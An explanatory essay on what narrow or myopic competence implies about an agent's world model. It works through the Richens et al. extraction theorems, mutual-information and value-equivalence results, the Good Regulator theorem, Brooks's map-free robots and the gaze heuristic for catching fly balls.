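# What narrow or myopic competence implies about an agent's world model

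## What agents, goals and world models mean here, and what broad competence implies

In research on artificial agents, a world model is an approximation of how an environment responds to an agent's actions. Engineers build some agents around an explicit world model that the agents use to plan. They train others, called model-free agents, to act well without a component dedicated to prediction. Whether a model-free agent still ends up with a world model depends a good deal on what it can do.

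Two robots work in the same office building. Given a nearby room or set of rooms as its goal, the first makes the single move most likely to get it there, and it can do nothing else. The second can carry out any errand, however long, such as collecting a parcel at reception, taking it to the fourth floor, coming back through the kitchen and finishing at the charger. What must each robot know about the building?

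The first robot needs only a ranking of its moves for each target. Suppose two doors lead into the storeroom, and one opens on 90% of pushes and the other on 60%. The robot should push the first door, and it should do the same if the figures are 9% and 6%. On a long errand, the best plan can also depend on the sizes of the probabilities. Suppose one route runs through five doors that each open 90% of the time, the other depends on a lift that works 70% of the time, and a single failure ends the errand. All five doors open with probability 0.9⁵, about 0.59, so the robot should take the lift. If each door opens 95% of the time, that probability rises to about 0.77 and the robot should take the doors, even though the best move at each door is still to push.

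Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) prove in *General agents need world models* that an agent that does well enough at enough multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an outsider can extract that model from the agent's choices. The result depends on how the paper defines "environment", "goal", "well enough" and "model".

### Environments, agents and goals

The environment is a controlled Markov process. It has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the probability p that taking action a in state s leads to a given next state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The process contains no reward to mark one state as better than another, so goals come from outside the environment.

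Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, uses a toy environment with five positions in a row and two actions, left and right. Each action succeeds with a fixed probability (p_L for left, p_R for right) and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Moving left from the leftmost position, or right from the rightmost, takes the agent to the middle. The layout and these two probabilities fully specify the environment's dynamics.

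An agent here is a goal-conditioned policy, a rule that takes the history so far and a goal and returns an action. It needs the history because the right action can depend on which parts of the goal are already done. For example, a robot told to visit the kitchen and then the lobby should turn one way in the corridor before it has been to the kitchen and the other way afterwards, though the corridor looks the same both times.

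The simplest goals specify some target states or actions and when the agent must reach them: now, at the next step, or eventually. Richens and colleagues combine these into composite goals in two ways. They put sub-goals in a sequence that the agent must achieve in order, and they offer alternatives, any one of which suffices. For example, a cleaning robot might have to do the kitchen and the living room in either order, then return to its charger. This goal has two alternatives, each a sequence of three sub-goals.

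The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth, n, so the cleaning robot's goal has depth 3. Depth does not measure time, so "eventually reach the roof" has depth 1 even if the roof is four hundred moves away. A myopic goal is much more restrictive, because the state immediately after the agent's first action determines whether the agent has met it.

An agent's regret, δ, is the gap between its chance of success and the best achievable chance, divided by the best achievable chance. It is 0 for an optimal agent and 1 for an agent that never succeeds. Suppose the agent starts in the middle of the row of five positions, and its goal is to reach either end and then be back in the middle at the very next step. An agent that always moves left succeeds with probability p_L, and one that always moves right succeeds with probability p_R. If p_L is 0.8 and p_R is 0.9, always moving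 left has a regret of 1 − 0.8/0.9, or about 0.11. A goal's difficulty alone doesn't increase regret, so an agent that succeeds one time in a hundred has zero regret if no policy could succeed more often.

Broad competence now has an exact meaning: regret of at most δ on every composite goal up to depth n.

### What counts as a world model

Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) finds it applied to predictive models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators, and systems that predict observations and actions together. Zhu deliberately defines it broadly, as a learned representation of some aspect of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions, so a floor plan of an office building would qualify.

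A floor plan would not qualify as a world model under the definition that Richens and colleagues use, because it does not give the chance that a door opens. For them, a world model is an approximation of the transition probabilities, with an estimate p̂ for each combination of state, action and next state. Their definition is less strict in another respect, because the estimates need not sit anywhere in the agent as a separate part, so long as someone can compute them from what the agent does. This is the sense of "world model" that matters for the theorem, and one can check such a model by comparing each p̂ with the true p.

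### How choices reveal a probability

Suppose an agent has regret of at most δ, with δ below 1, on every composite goal of depth up to n, where n is greater than 1. Richens and colleagues proved that its policy then determines an estimate of every transition probability in the environment, with an error of at most

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1−p) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) ).

The proof assumes that the agent's policy is deterministic, and that the environment is finite, fully observed and allows the agent to get from any state to any other. Cifuentes has since extended the result to stochastic policies, partial observation and simpler goals.

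An investigator can get the estimate without looking inside the agent, by setting it goals that work like bets and watching its first action. Suppose the robot stands at the storeroom door (s), pushes (a) and ends up inside (s′) with some probability p that the investigator does not know. The investigator gives the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can turn left first, and then it must push the door N times and get in at most k times. Or it can turn right first, and then it must push N times and get in more than k times. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, calls this first move a one-shot binary commitment, which tests whether the transition happens rarely or often.

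After that first move the robot has little left to decide. It has to go back to the door after each push, which in this kind of environment it can always do eventually, and each push succeeds with probability p regardless of how cleverly it got there. The number of successes, X, therefore follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = r) = [N! / (r!(N−r)!)] · pʳ · (1−p)ᴺ⁻ʳ.

So the robot's chance of success depends on whether it chooses the likelier alternative at the start, and which one is likelier depends on p. "More than k" is likelier when k is small, and "at most k" is likelier when k is large. The investigator raises k step by step from 0 and notes where the robot switches from the first to the second. An optimal agent switches at the median of X, which is always within one of Np.

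Here is the case of a door that opens with probability 0.3, with ten attempts.

| k | Chance of "at most k" | Chance of "more than k" | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.972 | more than 0 |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | more than 1 |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | more than 2 |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | at most 3 |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | at most 4 |

The switch comes at k = 3. The extraction procedure, which Richens and colleagues label Algorithm 1, subtracts a half from k and divides by the number of attempts, which gives 2.5/10, or 0.25. The true value is 0.3. Their proof of the bound above uses the switching point without subtracting the half, which here gives exactly 0.3. The two versions differ by 1/(2N) for N attempts, so the gap shrinks as N grows. Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21, with one sub-goal for the first move and two for each attempt, since the robot must reach the door and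 push, and must then land on the required side of it. For an optimal agent, the bound on the error at that depth is √(0.42/20), or about 0.145, and both estimates are well within that distance of the true value.

An imperfect agent's switching point can vary within limits, so it gives the investigator less information, though still a fair amount. Suppose the robot has a regret of up to 0.5. At k = 2 it may wrongly choose "at most 2", because that loses only 38% of the best achievable chance. At k = 3 it may wrongly choose "more than 3", which loses 46%. But at k = 1 or k = 4 the wrong choice would lose 82%, which exceeds the limit. The robot must therefore switch at 2, 3 or 4, and the procedure returns 0.15, 0.25 or 0.35 respectively.

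The bound is easier to read in terms of attempts. A goal with N attempts has depth n = 2N + 1, so the formula becomes √(p(1−p)/(N(1−δ))). With δ at 0, this is the standard deviation of the success rate a person would record after pushing the door N times. With an optimal agent, the investigator needs goals with 84 attempts to guarantee an error of no more than 0.05 on the storeroom door. If the agent has only a tenth of the best achievable chance of meeting its goals, 840 attempts are enough. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n even for agents that usually fail, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) highlights in its summary. The error is smaller still for near-optimal agents, falling roughly as δ/√n plus a term in 1/n when δ is small and n is large.

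The phrase "even for agents that usually fail" needs qualifying, because the agent must keep its regret under the same ceiling at every depth up to n, which gets harder as n grows. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that a suboptimal agent that looks only at the present state and the goal cannot keep its regret under any fixed ceiling below 1 over arbitrarily deep goals. A poor agent with bounded regret on very deep goals can be defined without contradiction, but such agents are probably rare.

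Covering the whole environment means repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state. With 20 states and 5 actions, that gives 2,000 probabilities, which together form a model one could use to simulate the environment without visiting it.

### What competence requires and what an agent has learned

The theorem shows that an agent cannot perform this well over this many goals without its choices revealing the transition probabilities. It does not establish how the agent chooses its actions. The agent might consult an internal simulator before every move, or it might be an enormous lookup table with a stored answer for each goal and history. Both would meet the performance requirement, and an investigator would extract the same probabilities from both. Richens and colleagues claim only that the model exists in the policy, not that the agent plans with it. Nayebi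 draws a related distinction between showing that an agent must represent something and having a procedure that recovers it.

An agent can also have learned more than its performance requires. For example, a robot might have an excellent model of the building but a faulty planner. It would do its errands badly, with maximal regret on some of them, so the theorem would not guarantee that it has a world model, even though it has one.

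Richens and colleagues saw something close to this when they tested their method. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random actions in it. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the regret bound that the theorem assumes did not hold for any of them. A simplified version of the extraction procedure still worked. At the deepest goals in the experiment, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.155 for the agents with the least training and 0.031 for those with the most. These agents did contain explicit models, although the procedure had no access to them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method can work when the theorem's assumption fails, but weaker evidence about agents that were not built around a model.

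A proof can show what any agent this capable must contain, but finding out what a particular agent contains requires examining it. Even if the agent's competence doesn't require some piece of knowledge, the agent may still have it. For example, a robot might be able to do its tasks without knowing how often the storeroom door opens, but it may have learned this anyway because the information was available during training and nothing discouraged the robot from keeping it.

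The gap is tolerable for a broadly competent agent, because the requirement is already so demanding. It widens for agents with narrow competence, meaning good performance on a limited set of goals, states or environments and no guarantee beyond them. The bound has n − 1 in its denominator, so it gives no finite limit on the error when n is 1. The proof also relies on offering the same agent many different bets, but many real systems have only one goal or a few. The remaining question is what follows if an agent is good only at single-step goals, or only at a handful of tasks.

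One view is that no world model is required, and Richens and colleagues proved this for purely myopic goals in a second theorem. Another is that a narrow agent needs a partial model. This fits the result in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, where Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) found that an optimal policy for even a single reward function carries a definite but incomplete amount of information about its environment. A third view is that a broad model may arise whether or not the tasks require one. Its supporters can point to *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, in which Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a handful of reward functions and recovered accurate dynamics from the agents even where the assumptions of their theorems failed.

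## The view that narrow competence requires no world model

The extraction bound does not limit the error for goals of depth 1. That alone does not show that an agent with short-sighted goals can do without a world model, because another method might recover the probabilities where the betting procedure fails. Richens and colleagues ruled out any such method for myopic goals with a second theorem, which is the best support for the view that narrow competence requires no model.

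### The theorem on myopic goals

Theorem 2 concerns an agent that is optimal for every myopic goal, like the first of the two office robots. The environment meets the same conditions as before and offers at least two actions. The smallest bound on |p̂ − p| that anyone can guarantee from the agent's policy is then 1. Any two probabilities differ by at most 1, so this bound adds no information.

Taken literally, this is slightly too strong, since someone who always guesses 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5, even without learning anything from the agent. The proof shows that, for any single transition, the policy is compatible with every value of p.

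The proof starts by simplifying the goals. A myopic goal may offer alternatives, such as being in the kitchen next or being in the lobby next, but these amount to a single goal of being in one of the two rooms next. Every myopic goal therefore comes down to a set Y of acceptable next states. If the robot is in state s and takes action a, it meets the goal with probability P(Y | s, a), and the optimal policy is

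π*(s, Y) = the action a with the largest P(Y | s, a).

To follow this policy, the robot needs only a table that lists one best action for each state and target set. The table doesn't have to include how likely the action is to work.

Suppose an investigator has the whole table and wants to know how often the storeroom door opens. They must allow for the possibility that all actions in the building have the same effect, so that the robot gets inside with probability p whatever it does at the door. Every action is then equally good for every target set, so any table is a correct table of best actions, whether p is 0.01 or 0.99. The investigator therefore can't narrow down p from the table, or from the policy, which contains nothing beyond the table.

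A less capable agent would be no more informative. If all actions have the same effect, every policy has zero regret on every myopic goal, so an agent's low regret doesn't rule out any value of p either.

Nayebi also concludes that "purely myopic" goals don't require an accurate world model, but uses the phrase for bets on a single attempt, which have depth 3 by the count used here. The robot meets such a goal if it turns left and then fails to open the door in one push, or turns right and then gets in with one push. An optimal robot's choice of turn still shows whether the door opens more than half the time. The policy gives no information about p only if every goal is decided by the state right after the first action.

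### Does the result depend on ties?

In the building used in the proof, all of the robot's actions have the same effect. A sceptic could object that the theorem depends on this. Actions in real environments have different effects, and Nayebi's own theorem rules out such a building by assuming that they do in at least one state. Perhaps the table of best actions would constrain p if ties were rare or absent.

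A short derivation shows that it would not. Take any environment and fix a state, so that P(Y | a) is the chance that action a leads into the target set Y. Choose any probability distribution Q over the next states and a small positive number ε. Now change the environment so that each action has its old effect with probability ε, and otherwise the next state comes from Q regardless of the action:

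P′(Y | a) = (1 − ε)Q(Y) + εP(Y | a).

When the robot compares two actions, a and b, the Q terms cancel:

P′(Y | a) − P′(Y | b) = ε[P(Y | a) − P(Y | b)].

Every difference between actions shrinks by the factor ε and none changes sign. An action that was strictly best for some target is still strictly best, so the table of best actions stays the same and no new ties appear. The individual probabilities, however, can move almost anywhere. For a single next state s′,

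P′(s′ | a) = (1 − ε)Q(s′) + εP(s′ | a),

which goes from εP(s′ | a) up to 1 − ε + εP(s′ | a) as Q(s′) goes from 0 to 1. If ε is small enough, this range includes any chosen value strictly between 0 and 1. Q can also give every state some probability, which keeps every state reachable from every other, as the theorem requires.

The smallest case has two actions and two outcomes. A robot in the corridor can push a red door or a blue door, and it ends up either in the storeroom or still in the corridor. The first row of the table describes the original building, and the other rows come from applying the substitution above to it.

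| Chance of getting in by red door | Chance of getting in by blue door | ε | Q(storeroom) | Best action for "storeroom next" | Best action for "corridor next" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | – | – | red | blue |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.025 | 0.5 | red | blue |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | about 0.0089 | red | blue |

For the middle row, 0.975 × 0.5 + 0.025 × 0.9 gives 0.51, and replacing 0.9 with 0.1 gives 0.49. The only other target sets are "either place" and "neither place", and the doors always tie on both. The robot therefore behaves the same in a building where the red door nearly always opens as in one where it hardly ever does.

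Multi-step bets would distinguish these buildings. With ten attempts at the red door, an optimal robot would switch to "at most k" successes at k = 9 if the door opens with probability 0.9, at k = 5 if the probability is 0.51, and at k = 0 if it is 0.02. The bet works because it makes the robot compare the door with a fixed number of successes, whereas a myopic goal only makes it compare one door with another.

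So the tie objection fails, except at the extreme values. If the red door is strictly better than the blue one, the red door can't have a probability of exactly 0, and the blue door can't have a probability of exactly 1. The robot's choices still reveal which door is better, and the case for a partial model starts from that.

### Is every good controller a model?

A much older theorem seems to contradict this view. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, set out to prove that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Their claim would cover narrow agents too, because a regulator can have a job as narrow as holding a room at one temperature. They concluded that model-making was compulsory rather than optional, and that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment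 to the extent that it is a successful and efficient regulator.

In their setup, the system is in a random state S, the regulator responds with R, and S and R together determine an outcome Z. The regulator succeeds to the extent that it makes the outcome predictable, which means keeping its entropy, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), low.

Suppose the regulator sometimes gives one response to a state and sometimes another, and that these lead to different outcomes. It could lower the entropy by always giving the response that leads to the more common of the two outcomes, so it isn't optimal. An optimal regulator may therefore vary its response to a state only when this doesn't change the outcome. The simplest optimal regulator never varies it, so its response is a function of the state, R = h(S). Conant and Ashby count the regulator as a model of the system because this function exists.

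Conant and Ashby's definition of a model allows a regulator's response to be a constant function of the system's state. For example, a device could control the light in a room by opening or closing a shutter. With the shutter open, the brightness depends on the weather, and with it closed, the room is always dark. A device that keeps the shutter closed forever makes the brightness perfectly predictable, so it is optimal by Conant and Ashby's measure. It also counts as a model of the weather by their definition, because its response is a function of the weather, in the trivial sense that it is the same in all weather.

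*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) raises this problem, and Richens and colleagues reject the theorem as evidence of a world model for the same reason. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) makes a similar complaint with a different example, a regulator that merely outputs a copy of the system's state. Such a regulator would count as a model however complicated the system was. Wentworth also points out that the proof assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, so it has nothing to reconstruct. Wentworth's repaired theorem does require a model, but under stronger conditions, including a rich set of tasks that the regulator may have to perform later. The original theorem shows that the best regulators don't need to randomise, which is compatible with the no-model view.

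A more recent theorem covers every good regulator and has the same sort of exception. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) call an agent a good regulator if, from some starting conditions, the agent and its environment stay within a set of acceptable states indefinitely. They work with deterministic systems that change in discrete steps. An observer can interpret each internal state of such an agent as a belief about which states the environment might be in, and these beliefs update consistently as the agent receives new input.

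Virgo and colleagues use a doorstop to show how little it can mean to attribute beliefs to a system. The doorstop has one internal state, so the observer assigns it one belief, that the environment is in one of the states from which things will stay acceptable. This belief never changes and never needs to. Virgo and colleagues accept that the interpretation is trivial, and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs would change with each clue. They also stress that the observer chooses the interpretation. In their construction, the observer takes the environment's true dynamics as the agent's model, so the transition probabilities come from the observer's knowledge rather than from anything found in the doorstop.

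Richens and colleagues have a similar objection to representation theorems in decision theory. These theorems, such as Savage's, show that an agent with sufficiently consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising some utility function given some beliefs. One may be able to fit beliefs and utilities even to a policy that picks actions at random, but that doesn't mean the policy contains anything true about the world. If "model" is defined so loosely that even the doorstop has one, then every competent agent has one, and the question of whether competence requires a model becomes trivial. Under the stricter definition, which requires estimates of the transition probabilities, the doorstop is competent without a model.

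### Robots that act without a map

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, defended the no-model view as an approach to building machines. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he proposed that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look at a door whenever it needs to doesn't have to store a description of the door. Brooks thought that loops of sensing and acting could produce all intelligent behaviour.

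Brooks's laboratory tried this out with a robot named Herbert, which wandered around offices looking for drink cans, picked one up and took it back to where it had started. Herbert kept no information for longer than three seconds, and its control routines sent each other no messages. The routine that found cans lined the robot up with a can. The arm's routines monitored the wheels and began to reach when the wheels stopped turning. The hand closed when something interrupted an infrared beam between its fingers, so it also worked if a person handed it a can. Herbert followed one set of turning rules when its hand was empty and another when it was holding something, so it did not have to remember that it was time to go back.

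Herbert picked up cans more than a hundred times and navigated for many hours, but it completed the whole errand only once, in a final demonstration. One run is weak evidence of reliability, but it shows that a machine can do a multi-step task with no map and almost no memory. Brooks added that Herbert appeared to plan paths and build maps but did neither, so an observer who inferred a model from its behaviour would have been wrong.

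Theorem 2 doesn't apply to Herbert, whose errand took many steps. Herbert was narrow in the other sense, of having a single long goal. It is also a less pure example than it seems, because its designers supplied whatever its turning rules reflected about the layout of offices. They carefully chose rules such as turning left after going south through a door so that Herbert would retrace its path.

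Brooks did allow that parts of a robot could hold partial models suited to their tasks, and that more general navigation might sometimes need a map. Maja Mataric's robot Toto, from the same laboratory, mapped landmarks as it explored and used the map to travel to whichever landmark it was given as a goal. Toto had to accept different destinations, whereas Herbert, which worked without a map, had only one errand.

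Kirsh (1991) drew a similar division in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, a reply to Brooks. Kirsh agreed that creatures can control a surprising amount of intelligent activity without reasoning if their perception picks out the properties that matter for the task, but thought there was a limit to how far a creature could go without concepts. This debate is more about concepts than transition probabilities, but it does not undermine the case for narrow competence without models.

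### Catching a ball without predicting it

The best-known natural example is a baseball fielder running to catch a fly ball. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* describes the standard model-based explanation, which comes from Saxberg. On this account, the fielder sees the ball's initial speed, direction and angle, internally simulates its flight, goes to the predicted landing place and waits there.

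Seville Chapman proposed a much simpler method that uses only how the ball's image rises in the fielder's view. Researchers now call it optical acceleration cancellation, and it is one of several strategies that people loosely group together as the gaze heuristic. Ignore air resistance, and suppose the ball comes straight towards the fielder with horizontal speed v and stays in the air for a time T. At time t its height is ½gt(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and its horizontal distance from the landing place is v(T − t). Someone standing at the landing place sees it at an angle α above the horizontal, with

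tan α = ½gt(T − t) / [v(T − t)] = gt / (2v).

For a fielder standing where the ball will land, tan α increases at a constant rate. If the fielder is too far forward, so that the ball will go overhead, tan α increases faster and faster. If the fielder is too far back, the increase slows down. The rule is therefore to run backwards when the increase speeds up and forwards when it slows down. A fielder who keeps the rate constant will meet the ball without knowing g, v, T or the landing place.

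*Paradoxical popups* (2008) reports that many studies of how people catch balls support a strategy of Chapman's type, and that it is the only strategy with support for balls hit directly towards the fielder. The strategy for sideways movement is less settled. One proposal is that fielders keep the ball's image moving in a straight line, but virtual reality experiments have cast doubt on this. Another is that they keep the ball at a constant bearing.

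Where fielders look provides another test. Chodosh and colleagues argued that a player like Willie Mays looks at the ball, predicts where it will land, runs there at full speed and waits. That player could look away during the run, whereas a player using Chapman's rule has to keep watching. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* examined this for both catchable and uncatchable balls. The continuous watching in its title favours the rule, but not decisively, because a fielder who predicts early might well keep watching to correct the prediction.

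The main objection is that people take time to plan and carry out movements, so *The predictive outfielder* argues that they need to predict the ball's future states. The optical strategies rely on continual correction instead. The study tested fielders under different gravities, which is a sensible way to separate the two explanations. Chapman's rule works for any constant g, so a change in gravity shouldn't confuse a fielder who uses it, but it should mislead one who relies on a simulation tuned to ordinary gravity.

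Behaviour that fits a simple rule can also come from a more complicated process. *Computational elements of natural vision* discusses a model of catching as stochastic optimal feedback control, in which the fielder keeps choosing the best movement given uncertain information about the ball. The review raises the questions of why people's catching fits different rules in different conditions and how they would decide when to switch. If one underlying calculation produces all of these patterns, a fielder can appear to follow simple rules while using a model of the ball's motion.

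The view that narrow competence requires no model can stand even if human fielders don't use Chapman's rule, as long as the rule works. A machine that followed the rule and contained nothing else would get to a ball coming straight at it, if it could run fast enough.

Chapman's rule doesn't, however, indicate whether the fielder can run fast enough to reach the ball. In *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) examined whether the rule could be extended to cover this by including the fielder's maximum speed and acceleration. They concluded that people don't judge whether a ball is catchable this way. So even if fielders do run by the rule, they have some other source of information about whether they will get there in time.

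### Needing no model and having none

An agent that needs no model may still have one. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a myopic goal can have any of 2²⁰ target sets, so a table of the best action for every state and target set has about 21 million entries. The agent could compute all of them from 2,000 transition probabilities. Storing a model takes much less memory than storing the table, so an agent with limited memory may use one even though Theorem 2 proves that it doesn't need an accurate model. The model could also be badly wrong without doing any harm. A robot that believed the red door opened 51% of the time and the blue door 49% would make perfect single-step choices even if the real figures were 90% and 10%.

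Ordinary training could also easily produce an accurate model. A common method is to train the agent to estimate each action's chance of success and take the action with the highest estimate. If the goal is to be in the storeroom at the next step, the chance that pushing the red door succeeds is the transition probability p. A robot that learned these estimates accurately for every single-state target would have a complete world model, even though it had trained only on myopic goals.

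The robot's choices would reveal none of those numbers, because it acts only on which estimate is highest, but someone who could read its internal estimates would find them all. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that a test based on the policy can underestimate what an agent knows, and that probing, or decoding information from a network's internal activity, may succeed where their method fails. Theorem 2 limits what an investigator can learn about the world from a myopic agent's choices, but not what the agent itself has learned.

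## The view that narrow competence requires a partial world model

On the partial-model view, every task requires some knowledge of the environment, in proportion to how much of the environment the task tests. For example, a robot in a building that can only rank its moves still has to rank them correctly, so an observer who knew nothing about the building would learn something about its doors by watching the robot's choices. On this view, a general agent needs a full model only because its tasks together test the whole environment.

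"In proportion" is vague without a way to measure the knowledge.

### How much one optimal policy reveals

Harwood and colleagues measure it in bits. Their agent has a single reward function, which assigns a fixed number to each state, and its policy picks one action for each state. An observer knows the states, the actions and the reward function, but treats all possible sets of transition probabilities as equally likely. The observer then learns which policy is optimal. The mutual information between the environment and the policy is the average amount by which this reduces the observer's uncertainty about the environment, and it comes to exactly

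|S| log₂|A| bits,

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The reward function makes no difference, as long as it isn't the same in every state.

The proof sorts every possible environment into bins according to which policy is optimal there. A policy assigns one of |A| actions to each of |S| states, so there are |A|^|S| policies, each with its own bin. If the bins have equal volume and do not overlap, learning the optimal policy narrows the environment down to one of |A|^|S| bins, which provides log₂(|A|^|S|) = |S| log₂|A| bits of information.

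A symmetry argument shows that the bins have equal volume. If one policy pushes the red door in the corridor and another pushes the blue door, we can swap the two doors' transition probabilities, and do the same in every other state where the policies differ. The second policy then moves through the altered building exactly as the first moved through the original. Because rewards depend only on which states the agent visits, the second policy is optimal after the swap if the first was optimal before it. The swap therefore matches each environment in one bin with an environment in the other, and it preserves volume because it only reorders the transition probabilities. The argument doesn't cover the bets in the extraction theorem, because those require particular actions.

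Two bins overlap wherever two policies tie. The difference between two policies' scores is an analytic function of the transition probabilities, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For any two policies, Harwood and colleagues construct an environment in which one scores higher, so the difference is not zero everywhere, and the ties that do exist take up no volume.

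With 20 states and 5 actions there are about 95 trillion policies, so identifying the optimal one takes 20 × log₂5, or about 46 bits. The environment has 2,000 transition probabilities, of which 1,900 are free, because the 20 probabilities for each state and action must sum to one. Each free parameter is a real number, so no finite number of bits could specify it exactly. Narrowing the environment down to one part in 95 trillion is equivalent, in 1,900 dimensions, to shortening the range of each parameter by about 1.7%.

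Harwood and colleagues' restriction to optimal policies matters more than their choice of a uniform prior. They get the same figure for any prior that stays the same when the actions are relabeled, and they show that no other prior gives a higher average. They leave open how much information a policy carries if it is only nearly optimal, or if it uses memory or randomness.

Their theorem for a finite number of steps also covers a single step, provided that the agent could start in any state. This condition is needed because an agent that always starts in the corridor and moves once never uses its policy's entry for the kitchen, so policies that differ only in the kitchen would perform equally well in every environment. The observer would then learn only log₂5, or about 2.3 bits, from the one action that affects performance. If the agent can start anywhere, a policy that is optimal for one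 step carries the same 46 bits as one that is optimal over an unlimited future.

A myopic goal such as "be in the storeroom next" is a one-step reward function of this kind, with a high reward for the storeroom and a low reward everywhere else. So a myopic policy carries information about the environment, even though Richens and colleagues proved that such a policy gives no useful bound on any transition probability.

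### Why one bit gives no bound

The two doors in the corridor show how both results can be true. Suppose the red door opens with probability p_r and the blue door with probability p_b, and the observer initially considers every pair of values equally likely. The pairs fill a unit square. When the robot pushes the red door to get into the storeroom, the observer can discard the half of the square where p_b is larger. Halving the possibilities gives one bit of information, which matches the formula for one state with two actions.

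Averaging over the remaining half of the square also raises the observer's expected value for p_r from 1/2 to 2/3 and lowers the expected value for p_b from 1/2 to 1/3. The expected squared error of the observer's best guess for each door falls by a third. The probability that the red door opens less than one time in ten drops from 10% to 1%.

Even so, the observer can exclude almost no value of either probability. Any range certain to contain p_r would still have to run from 0 to 1.

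Richens and colleagues' theorem is about guarantees that must hold in the worst case, while Harwood and colleagues calculate an average under a uniform prior. The worst-case proof uses a building where every action has the same effect. Such buildings have probability zero under the uniform prior, so they don't affect the average.

The prior also affects what this average information is about, though not how much of it there is. Suppose the observer thinks the two doors' probabilities of opening differ by at most 0.01 but could both be anywhere from nearly 0 to nearly 1. The robot's choice still provides one bit, since either door could be the better one, but it moves the observer's estimate of p_r by at most 0.005. Nearly all of the information is about how the doors compare rather than how often either one opens.

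This supports a modest version of the partial-model view. A randomly chosen policy would have about one chance in 95 trillion of being optimal for a given reward function, so a robot in a complicated building is very unlikely to have an optimal policy by luck. The information behind the policy has to come from training or, as with Herbert's turning rules, from a designer. But the robot needs only a correct set of comparisons between actions. Those comparisons don't contain an estimate of any transition probability, so they fall short of a partial model in the stricter sense used here.

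### Models that are accurate only where the task needs it

An agent that plans needs more than comparisons, because it has to calculate how good each action is. Many planning methods do this with a value function, v, which gives the total future reward that the agent can expect from each state. They improve v by repeatedly applying a Bellman update. For a policy π, the updated value of state s is the expected value of

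r + γv(s′),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the discount factor γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The transition probabilities enter only through the average of v over the possible next states. A model can get the individual probabilities wrong and still get this average right.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm et al., 2020) turned this observation into a definition. Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions if they produce the same Bellman updates for every policy and function in those sets. An agent that plans only with those policies and functions can use either model and get the same results.

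Here is a small example with two buildings. A robot in the corridor has to be on its charger after exactly two moves. It can take the lift or the ramp, which lead to the kitchen or the lobby, though the ramp sometimes leaves it in the corridor. The kitchen and the lobby each have a guide rail that puts the robot on the charger at the next step with probability 0.8, whatever the robot does. There is no direct route from the corridor to the charger.

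| | Building A | Building B |
|---|---|---|
| Lift leads to kitchen / lobby | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.9 |
| Ramp leads to kitchen / lobby / corridor | 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.5 | 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.5 |
| Chance of reaching charger by lift | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance of reaching charger by ramp | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Best action for "kitchen next" | lift | ramp |

The buildings are quite different, but not in any way that matters for the charging task. A robot in building A with a perfect model of building B would correctly choose the lift and correctly predict its chance of success. All it needs to know about the lift is that it always leads to a room with a rail. If someone asked the robot to be in the kitchen next, it would take the ramp and succeed 25% of the time, compared with 90% for the lift. Its regret would be about 0.72.

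Adding the kitchen goal rules out building B as an adequate model of building A. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that as the sets of policies and functions grow, the set of value-equivalent models can only shrink, and with enough policies and functions only the true model is left. In the environment with 1,900 free parameters, one deterministic policy and one non-constant function fix one average in each of the 20 states, which leaves 1,880 dimensions in which a model can be wrong. With five policies that between them try every action in every state, each function fixes 100 averages instead of 20, so 19 sufficiently different functions determine the whole environment. Letcher and colleagues apply the same principle in the other direction, proving conditions on an agent's goals under which only one model is consistent with its value estimates.

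A partial model can be enough even for a task with no time limit. In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) require only that a model give the correct value function for each policy, with the reward function held fixed. They prove that many models can meet this condition even when it applies to every possible policy. Planning with any of these models produces an optimal policy for the real environment. If part of the state never affects the reward, such as the background of an image, the model can represent it as changing in any way.

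Leaving out irrelevant details helps when a model has limited capacity. In 2020, Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent models with conventional ones, which are trained to predict the next state as accurately as possible. They restricted the models' complexity and used small environments, including a grid of four rooms and the task of balancing a pole on a cart. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, most clearly under the tightest restrictions. A conventional model uses some of its capacity on details that don't affect the task.

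Value equivalence shows what is sufficient for an agent that plans with values, but competence may require less. The robot in building A could do the charging task with only the instruction to take the lift, without knowing the figure of 0.8. The results therefore support the partial-model view most strongly for agents known to plan.

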